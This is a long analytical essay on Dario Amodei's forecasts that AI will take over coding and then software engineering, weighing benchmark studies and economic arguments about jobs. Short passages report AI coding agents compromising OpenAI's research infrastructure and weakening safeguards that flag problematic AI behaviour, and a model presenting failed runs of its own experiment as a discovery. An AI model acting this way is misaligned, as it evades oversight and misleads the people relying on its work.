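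Patel and Amodei also disagreed about what counts as end to end. Patel objected that part of an engineer's job is writing long memos about a grand vision, which no automatic test can check. Amodei answered that this was the company's job, not the software engineer's, but he accepted that engineers write design documents. AI can do all of an engineer's job sooner if Amodei's definition of that job leaves more of the open-ended decisions to other people.

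### The gap between the two stages

Amodei didn't tell Kamath how much longer software engineering would last than coding, but his other forecasts imply a gap of roughly four to 23 months. He expected AI to be writing essentially all code by March 2026. AI would be doing the whole job of software engineering four to ten months later according to his Davos forecast, and 11 to 23 months later according to his forecast to Patel.

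An Indian engineering degree takes four years, so a student who enrolled in the summer of 2026 will graduate in 2030, at least two years after the latest of these dates. If Amodei is right about the timing, it would be a mistake to switch from a course on programming to one on software engineering because he said the second "will take longer".

He may well be wrong about it. His forecast for the industry's code is already more than a year overdue. If the later forecast were delayed by three years, it would fall in early 2031, after the student had started work. Even his outer limit of ten years would leave a 2030 graduate with less than six years before models could do the whole job.

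These dates are for what AI can do, but a graduate cares more about whether anyone is hiring. Amodei expects companies to adopt AI faster than any earlier technology, but with delays for legal checks, security reviews and persuading managers. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thought AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years, but allowed one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. His forecasts therefore allow for a gap of several years between AI being able to do a job and people losing it. That gap could matter more to a student than the one between coding and software engineering.

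### The objection that he sells the tools

A forecast that AI will soon do a software engineer's whole job is also an advertisement for Claude Code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a mid-year analyst note, put the product's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of enterprise coding at 54%. Such a forecast helps to sell Anthropic's shares too, and the company was then preparing to offer them to the public. Fortune (2026) discussed its confidential filing on 1 June, and according to *The making of Anthropic*, the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

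Kamath raised a broader version of this with Amodei, asking whether his talk of the greater good was just what a company has to say. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei replied that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" and isn't an effective marketing strategy. He asked people to judge Anthropic by its actions. His examples included holding back an early version of Claude in 2022, which he said probably lost the company its lead in consumer AI, and supporting regulation that its competitors opposed.

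This is a reasonable defence of his warnings that AI could be dangerous, but it doesn't cover his forecast about coding. Programmers may hear that forecast as a warning, while their employers hear that Anthropic's product can do expensive work. Amodei was open with Patel about the selling: "We do everything we can to promote it."

Amodei's interest is a good reason to check his claims against other people's evidence, though it doesn't make them false. That evidence is mixed. Chen and Stratton found that much of the gain from coding agents is held up in review, which suggests a smaller benefit than a salesman would promise. Kwa, however, thinks Anthropic's researchers have gained more than the company's cautious statement in April might suggest. A salesman would also be unlikely to volunteer an estimate as low as Amodei's 15 to 20% speed-up, and Anthropic published a lower share of AI-written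 code than its own leaders had been quoting.

Amodei's forecast about code written outside Anthropic was the one that failed. Staff at his company build AI coding tools, get new models before the public does and have good reason to use them. Someone in his position could overestimate how quickly a bank or a food distributor would adopt them, even with nothing to sell.

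## What AI systems can do in coding and in the rest of the job

AI took over coding before most other office work largely because a computer can check code without a person's help. Suppose the clinic that wanted online rebooking doesn't let patients move an appointment less than 24 hours beforehand. A test of that rule creates a fake appointment for 9 a.m. tomorrow, tries to move it at 10 a.m. today, and reports a failure if the move goes through. The test takes a fraction of a second and costs very little to run thousands of times.

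AI companies use such tests to train models by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. By this stage the model has already learned what programs look like, by predicting text that includes a great deal of published code. Training on coding problems then goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a problem and the files it needs, in a closed-off copy of a computer system.
2. It attempts the problem many times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
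3. A computer runs the tests on every attempt.
4. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely.
5. The cycle starts again with another problem.

Nobody has to read the code. Training a model to design the rebooking page would be much slower, because experts would have to judge each attempt and would often disagree. Some design flaws also take years to appear, as the fault in the clinic's reminders did.

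Amodei told Patel that models' scores on mathematics contests are "log-linear" in training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. A company with enough checkable exercises can therefore reliably improve its model, though each further gain costs more.

Programmers have published a huge number of such exercises. Sites like GitHub store programs along with their history of changes, which often includes a user's report of a fault, the change that fixed it and a new test to confirm the fix. An AI company can restore a project to its state just before the fix, give the model the report, and run the test on the code it writes. SWE-bench Verified, until recently one of the best-known measures of coding ability, consists of exercises like this. There is no comparable public record of how clinics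 decide who gets a freed appointment.

Patel suggested that AI models have another advantage in software because much of what new employees usually spend months learning about how their company works is in the codebase, the full program text of a project. He called this an "external scaffold of memory" and doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that, if so, a model can learn what it needs by reading the codebase instead of spending six months learning on the job. Models could take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which he thought would take a person days or weeks to read. He said an agent's lack of experience at the company isn't among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code.

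Naur's second compiler group suggests a limit to this, since it had the full program text and still misjudged the design. People who use Claude Code often have the understanding that group lacked and can correct the agent, so the lack of complaints doesn't show how well the agent would manage alone. Patel's point also implies that AI will be slower to take over work that leaves no written record, such as learning from the clinic's receptionists that an interpreter is coming too.

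### Whether the skill carries over

Amodei had slight doubts about tasks that nobody can check automatically, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, and Patel took this as a bad sign. People become good at both checkable and uncheckable tasks, so if models improve mainly where a computer can check their work, they may not be acquiring a general ability. Software engineering includes plenty of work that automated tests can't check. Patel argued that if skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to this work, AI could master every checkable task and still not automate the job.

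"We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," Amodei answered. He cited the early history of language models as a precedent. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and its skill didn't transfer well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2, trained on a broad range of internet text, could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though nobody had trained it to do that. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In his pessimistic case, models do all the tasks that can be checked and many that can't, but some gaps remain.

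The precedent is relevant, but broad training was easier to arrange for text because the internet already existed. Companies have to build most reinforcement learning exercises, and it is hard to turn a design decision into an exercise. Amodei also gave Patel no measurements of how much skill carries over.

Progress is uneven even between fields where computers can check the answers, and a model can lead at difficult intellectual work in general without being the best at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues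 (2026) ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

### Code that passes its tests

A change can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a shared project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are established tools for Python programmers. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

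Maintainers sometimes reject good work by people too, so the researchers also had them review human-written changes, and the figure of about half is adjusted for this. Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, according to a summary on daily.dev. They objected to poor code quality, changes that broke other parts of the program and changes that didn't do what they were meant to. Many rejections were for such functional errors, not for style, The Decoder reports. An agent that leaves the original fault in place hasn't finished even the coding, so the test scores overstated AI's progress on the first stage of Amodei's forecast as well as the second.

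The agents had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from a reviewer and try again, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study doesn't measure how often maintainers would accept current models' work.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI examined benchmarks built from real projects and found that the attached tests can reject valid solutions because they were written to confirm one particular fix. Bad tests may therefore lower a model's score, though a high score may still include code that no maintainer would accept.

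A single accepted change reveals little about how a program holds up over the years. Some newer tests come closer to measuring this by giving an agent one requirement after another and making it build on its own earlier code. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which are now about ten months old, scored higher on such a test than older models had, but they still failed at most of its stages. They mostly got the algorithms right but made mistakes in working out exactly what each new requirement covered. This difficulty is close to the one Winters and colleagues put at the centre of software engineering.

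Some of OpenAI's evaluators said on the podcast Latent Space that they want future coding tests to cover longer tasks, open-ended design decisions, maintainability and the building of real products, with knowledgeable people judging the quality. Most of this is outside coding in the narrow sense. It's also expensive to mark by hand, which makes it harder to use for training.

### Experienced developers against the clock

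METR's early 2025 trial timed experienced developers on whole tasks. They felt faster with AI but were slower. The 16 participants chose 246 tasks from the to-do lists of large open-source projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote in January that with the models released around November 2025, a lot of much harder coding problems had suddenly come within reach (Willison, 2026).

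METR ran a follow-up in late 2025. Returning developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, according to METR (2026). Newly recruited developers needed an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

The true gain was probably larger, because some developers and tasks never entered the experiment. Developers who won't work without AI have good reason to refuse a trial that forbids it on half of the tasks, and those who do take part may hold back the tasks where AI helps most. METR judged that AI had probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, but that these selection effects kept the study from showing by how much, so it decided to redesign the study.

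*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the follow-up and found speed-ups of between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The higher estimates use deliberately generous assumptions to see how much the selection effects could matter.

Besides writing code, developers in both trials had to understand the problem, explain it to the AI, wait for an answer and decide whether to trust it, so even a large gain in coding speed could barely shorten the whole task. The participants in the first trial also knew their projects well, which left less for an AI to tell them, and a newcomer to the same code might have gained more.

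### Running systems and writing the code for them

OpenAI's figures don't fit a simple progression from coding to the rest of the job. Its researchers hand tasks to coding agents throughout the day, and its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the agents finish them without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

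Between August and mid-October the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing serving code, which lets a finished model answer users' requests. A training run is the long computation that tunes a model. Monitoring one is like watching the clinic's new page after the launch, which is part of software engineering but not of coding. The agents therefore succeeded more often at a task outside coding than at one kind of coding.

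Part of the difference may come from how the two jobs are checked. An agent that watches a training run can read the run's measurements as they arrive, and a person can usually confirm an alarm quickly. Code for serving models has to work fast on many chips while users send requests, and a small test can't reproduce those conditions. The comparison may also be unfair, since the monitoring tasks could have been shorter or easier. AI can still write some performance-critical code. Amodei told Patel that some people at Anthropic who used to write low-level code for chips now leave it to Claude.

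As OpenAI warned, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October, so the doubling doesn't measure only improvement in the models. A task that an agent can't finish unaided may still be worth delegating. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

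Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to criticise METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Naam calculated that the 80% horizon extrapolated from METR's benchmark is 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. The benchmark figure is an estimate from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But one would expect a gap in this direction if benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and colleagues' requests don't.

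The agents have already changed how OpenAI's researchers get technical help. The online publication Every reports that one night, while a researcher and the on-call infrastructure engineer slept, an agent with access to the company's internal systems diagnosed a fault, tried possible fixes and had the researcher's data ready by morning. OpenAI's September report suggests that this wasn't an isolated case, since several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them.

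Agents with that much access can also do harm. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. EconoTimes mentions a later incident report about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company might therefore keep people in charge of its running systems longer than it would if it considered only the agents' success rates.

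### Whether judgement comes last

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather the background and use tools much as an employee would. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

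Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

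One of the failures shows what Epoch means by judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The code ran as written, but Astra then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models' abilities, when an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

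METR's latest capability tests show the same pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR still found that some abilities were growing exponentially.

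These results fit Amodei's order, with judgement lagging behind coding, but the two aren't clearly separate. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run, even though suggesting a direction seems to need more judgement.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples, the same model included too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart.

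It may be more useful to separate choosing how to reach a clear goal from choosing the goal. An acceptable basic chart is easy to recognise, but METR's researchers had to decide whether a new test was worth having. Similarly, at the clinic, an agent might be very good at choosing the database settings that make the rebooking page load fastest, but poor at noticing that the receptionists will hate the page.

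OpenAI's figures on monitoring similarly suggest that whether a computer or a person can quickly check the result may matter more than whether the task is coding. If so, Amodei's order would be right on average, because coding has more checkable tasks than the rest of software engineering, but it would be a poor guide to any particular task. Companies can also make more work checkable by collecting experts' judgements, which would let them train models on that work.

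### Which engineering tasks still lag

By late 2026, an agent given clear rules would probably write most of the clinic's page, including routine tests. Tracing the reminder fault no longer looks like work that only people can do either, as long as the agent can inspect both programs and their records. In Naur's account, tracing such faults took years of familiarity with the system. Agents can also do much of the monitoring after a launch.

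The evidence that AI systems can do the work is weaker for code that has to last. Agents in the METR study broke other parts of programs, and the models of early 2026 struggled as requirements were added. AI systems are also weak at writing code for demanding live systems, at least at OpenAI. They also lag behind at deciding what to build and at recognising that a result is wrong even though the program ran.

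People's use of agents shows a similar division. OpenAI's September report sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August that category had grown, but technical help and monitoring had also increased notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of the output. These results reflect what researchers chose to delegate, and they may keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or the company holds them responsible for it.

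The lag may not last long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

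A speed-up of that size could come mostly from faster coding or from help with the whole research process. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which.

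## The argument that the last five per cent keeps people employed

Amodei gave Kamath one main argument for why people could go on working in software after AI does most of the job:

1. AI does 95% of a task and a person does the other 5%.
2. That person becomes 20 times as productive.
3. So the person is still worth employing.

Amodei has used versions of this argument for years. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Societas quotes, AI does 90% of a job and the remaining 10% "expands to continue to employ almost everyone". He used the 90% figure again in May 2026, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated this as a change in his message and wondered whether Anthropic's political troubles had made optimism more useful. But the 2024 essay already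 contained both the optimistic argument and a warning that it would fail in the long run.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Someone who is 20 times as productive can still lose their job if customers don't want 20 times as much, or be badly paid if many others can do the same 5%.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, and AI takes over 95 of them without creating any new work for the person. The person now needs five hours per task and can finish 20 such tasks in the original 100. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the time, output per hour of human work rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The factor is 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%.

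When the automated share of a job is high, small changes in that share greatly change the result. The gain is about 17-fold at 94% and 25-fold at 96%, and nobody can measure a job that precisely. The share also has to be of working time, not lines of code.

Amodei's version leaves out the time spent checking the AI's work. Suppose reviewing that work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand. The 95 hours then become 9.5 hours of review, and with the five hours of remaining work the task takes 14.5 hours. The gain is about 6.9 times, not 20, and the person spends about two-thirds of the time checking. If the AI does 99% of the work, the gain is still only 9.2 times, and it can never exceed 10 unless review gets faster.

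Even a 6.9-fold speed-up is far above the 15 to 20% that Amodei estimated that same month for a whole company, where coding is only part of the work.

### Why a small remaining part can matter so much

The formula is Amdahl's law for the case where AI does its share instantly. The last 5% matters because it then determines how long the whole job takes. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to a whole economy, with "weak links" in place of slow steps. In their model, growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks, but remarkably slowly, because extra output from the automated tasks is a poor substitute for the work that people still do.

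Automating some of a worker's tasks may also help them do the remaining ones better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend longer on the rest.

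In a made-up example, a job has four tasks and a 40-hour week. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the four qualities multiplied together. With ten hours on each task, the value is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If machines take over two of the tasks at the same quality of 10, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the others, and the value rises to 40,000. Someone who only counted tasks would expect it to double. The fourfold gain is generous, because quality rarely keeps rising in proportion to hours. If the machines' work has a quality of only 5, the value falls back to 10,000 and the employer gains nothing.

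Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their jobs. They also think common measures of exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI can do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this.

But the remaining work can be vital and still pay badly if almost anyone can do it. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the easier or the more expert parts of a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software. The clerk is left with the exceptions and the clients, so fewer people qualify for the job, and wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people qualify, and employment can rise while wages fall.

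Whether the last 5% keeps software engineers employed depends on what that work is. If it is telling an agent what a clinic needs, the clinic's manager can do it, but few people can judge whether a design will hold up through ten years of changes. The agents of late 2026 still lag at writing code that has to last, which for now favours engineers who have maintained such code.

Employers can also divide the work differently. In Demirer's model of AI at work, job boundaries stay fixed in the short run, but firms redraw them in the long run. Gans expects firms to do this quickly in software, separating oversight, client relations and technical work. The last 5% of the old job may then be split among three people, some of whom may not be engineers.

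### Comparative advantage doesn't set a decent wage

Amodei called his 5% argument "comparative advantage", but that term means something different. His 5% seems to be work that AI can't yet do well. Comparative advantage depends on who gives up least by doing a task, so people would have something to trade even if AI were better at everything.

Suppose an AI can produce either 100 units of code or 20 designs in an hour, while a person can produce either one unit of code or one design. The AI gives up five units of code for each design it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person should design and the AI should code.

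But a customer can also buy a design from the AI for 50 cents, so nobody has reason to pay more than that for the person's hour. Designing is still the better choice, since an hour of coding is worth only 10 cents, but nobody can live on 50 cents an hour.

The limit depends on the price of AI. If scarcity raised the price of an AI hour to $1,000, the same person's hour would be worth up to $50. Someone who relies on comparative advantage for a good wage is therefore betting that AI will stay expensive compared with what it produces. Noah Smith, an economist often cited for the optimistic view, explains in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that he meant such jobs were possible, not certain, however good AI gets.

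*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds the same limit for a whole economy in which AI can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does. In the example, that is three minutes of AI time. Workers' share of national income falls towards zero, although a tiny share of an enormously larger economy could still leave people no poorer than today.

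Amodei had made much the same objection a month before he met Kamath, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the logic of comparative advantage starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny costs of dealing with a person could outweigh the benefit. In the example, the AI is only 20 times better at design, and three minutes of its time cost 50 cents. If it needed more than three minutes to brief the person and check the design, the person's help wouldn't be worth having even for free.

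Even if people keep their jobs, those jobs may get worse. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes this point in reply to optimists who rely on comparative advantage. It lists pressure on wages, the collapse of entry-level routes into professions, and owners of capital keeping most of the gains.

### How much more software would people buy?

The number of people an industry needs depends on how its customers respond to price, which economists measure with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1, halving the price roughly doubles the quantity people buy. If *e* is below 1, the quantity rises by less than that, and if it is above 1, it rises by more.

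Suppose engineers become 20 times as productive and the price of software falls in step, to a twentieth. Customers then buy 20^*e* times as much. Each unit takes a twentieth of the labour, so the industry needs 20^*e*/20, or 20^(*e* − 1), of the labour it needed before. The same formula works for other gains:

| Gain in productivity | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 times (95% automated, with review) | 38% of the old labour | 100% | 263% |
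| 20 times (95%, no review) | 22% | 100% | 447% |
| 100 times (99%, no review) | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

A bigger productivity gain raises employment only if demand is elastic. At *e* = 0.5, a 20-fold gain puts nearly four in five engineers out of work, and going from 95% to 99% automation cuts the number still employed by more than half.

The table assumes that customers get the whole saving. If software firms keep some of it and the price falls only to a tenth, then at *e* = 1 customers buy ten times as much and the industry needs half as many people. At *e* = 1.5 it needs about 1.6 times as many, instead of 4.5.

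Amodei appealed to elastic demand in May when he cited Jevons' paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. But DeLong (2026) explains in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* that whether efficiency has this effect depends on how many potential uses are still unprofitable at the current price. He adds that the steam engine made coal barons rich and horse breeders poor.

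Amodei's argument therefore depends most on how elastic demand for software is, and he has never given a figure for it. Gans tells forecasters to ask how elastic demand is, but doesn't give a figure for software either. There is some reason for optimism. The clinic doesn't want 20 rebooking pages, but it might want a staff rota that shows who speaks Polish, a stock check for the vaccine fridge and a dozen other programs that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Large companies have long lists of such programs.

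However, the formula measures the amount of labour but not who does it, so more software doesn't have to mean more software engineers. A receptionist who can describe the rota to an agent may get working software without hiring anybody, and the last 5% then becomes part of the receptionist's job.

Customers also need time to think of new uses. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei warned in May that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the economy this hard could cause "this big disruption". He said companies could do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". Companies can plan layoffs faster than they can invent products that need the spare engineers.

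### What happened to the radiologists

Amodei's main evidence was the radiologists who kept their jobs and now, he said, walk patients through their scans.

He is right about the numbers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do the job better in five to ten years, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. That period has now passed. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. It puts the average income that year at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives $571,000. CNN reports an official projection that radiology jobs will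 grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The part about patients is mostly wrong. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent most of the rest supervising examinations, teaching and talking to other doctors, and only "occasionally" talked to patients. A reader commented at Works in Progress, which first published the article, that talking to colleagues took just 17.8% of the time in that study, and that many radiologists don't teach or carry out procedures. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* averaged two observational studies and found that performing and interpreting examinations took 66.7% of radiologists' time.

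In a European survey, *The identity and role of the radiologist in 2020*, 76% of radiologists said they regularly met patients face to face. Of those, 89% did so during ultrasound examinations and 52% during MRI or CT scans. But explaining the result has traditionally been the job of the doctor who ordered the scan, as *Communicating with patients in the age of online portals* points out.

Radiologists still do most of the old 95% of their job, so they haven't moved on to a new 5%. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of them used AI at all. Most of the available models looked for a single condition in a single type of image, and their performance could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they hadn't been trained on. The models have improved since, but there are other barriers to using them. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works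 without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover it.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. If Katz is right, the rules are protecting many radiologists' jobs. Software engineers have much less such protection, since a clinic doesn't need a licensed engineer to sign off on its booking page.

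Radiology offers some evidence that demand can rise with productivity. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, and within a year radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Faster results made scans more useful, so doctors ordered more of them.

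The growth also has causes other than cheaper or faster scans. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) points to an ageing population, since older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else, and to emergency doctors who order scans partly for fear of lawsuits. Neither has an obvious counterpart in software.

The changes predicted for radiology are also much smaller than the ones in Amodei's argument. According to Watts, the task-based study predicts that AI will cut radiologists' hours by 33% over five years. Radiologists would then be about 1.5 times as productive, and only about 50% more scans would be needed to keep them all busy. If software engineers became 20 times as productive, customers would have to want 20 times as much software to keep them all busy.

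In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seemed to take the absence of one as a sign that the film was clean. Engineers who approve an agent's code could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer who spends a tenth of the time may also catch far fewer errors than somebody who did the work.

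### Farmers, factory workers and horses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies the argument to the history of farming. Better ploughs first made farmers more efficient at parts of the job and raised their wages. Seed drills and threshing machines then did some parts entirely. Even when machines did 90% of the work, he writes, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages and perhaps even the number of farmers kept rising. Eventually machines such as combine harvesters did almost everything, and farm employment fell steeply. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now the figure is in the low single digits.

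The 5% argument describes only the middle of this story, when a job can thrive for a while before it shrinks. Amodei didn't mention farming to Kamath, whose listeners might have found it less comforting than the radiology example.

The effect on jobs also depends on how elastic demand is. People who can afford 20 times as much food don't eat 20 times as much, so farming needed fewer workers once it became productive enough. Demand for software has no such obvious limit, which is a reason to think engineers may fare better.

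Workers as a whole ended up better off. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describe how mechanisation destroyed farming jobs but created factory jobs, and how gradually employment shifted. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts real income per American worker at about 25 times its level in the late eighteenth century. But a student choosing a profession is in the position of somebody deciding whether to become a farmer, and the later success of farmers' grandchildren in office jobs is only a partial comfort.

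Horses did worse than farm workers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how the economist Wassily Leontief, who was worried about human workers, compared them with horses. In 1910 horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war, after decades of rapid technical progress. By 1960 engines had replaced them in all three, and the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%. Farm workers could move to factories because the new machines couldn't do factory work unaided, but horses had no other work to move to.

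Amodei thinks AI could follow the course of farming, but "would bet pretty strongly against it". One reason is the speed of the change. Another is that AI is coming to match people's general mental abilities, so it will also be good at many of the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. He also worries that AI is moving up from the less able workers to the most able, which people can't escape by retraining as they could if it affected only one trade.

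Economists at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, consider three scenarios without committing to one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models workers who lose jobs to AI and have to look for work in other occupations between 2026 and 2030. The scenarios are modest, "substantial" and "extreme", and unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the modest one.

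### Why it gets harder at 99%

"At some point you get to 99%, and then it becomes harder," Amodei told Kamath, according to The Singju Post. By his arithmetic it should get easier, because a person who does the last 1% is 100 times as productive. He didn't explain why it becomes harder, but his essay suggests an answer. If a machine makes widgets and people only load the raw material, he writes, they can make 100 times as many widgets. This works as long as the machine can't learn to load itself. The last 1% is an obvious target for AI companies, which look for whatever their models do badly, collect examples and train the next model on them, often closing the gap within months.

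In the four-task example, a worker with one task left puts all 40 hours into it, so a machine has to reach a quality of 40 to do as well. At the start, a machine needed a quality of only 10 to match the worker on any one task. On this view, the last task is the hardest to automate. But automating it also saves the employer the whole salary, so the employer may accept worse work.

The economist Alex Imas, whose arguments Amodei cited in May, writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that putting AI into an existing organisation is expensive, so a firm is more likely to pay for it if it can automate a whole job. That incentive is stronger for jobs with fewer tasks. An engineer whose work has shrunk to one valuable task is therefore more productive than before but also a better candidate for replacement.

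For Amodei, the remaining human work is valuable because everything else has to wait for it. The long run in Restrepo's model is bleaker, because the economy has automated all the work that growth depends on and could grow without any work still left only to people.

Both accounts can be right about different periods. For a student, the length of the first period matters more than whether the gain is 20-fold or sevenfold, and on the schedule Amodei gave Patel, that period could end before a new student graduates. Radiologists have had ten good years since Hinton told people to stop training them, but AI still hasn't taken over most of their work.

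## What has happened to jobs for young programmers

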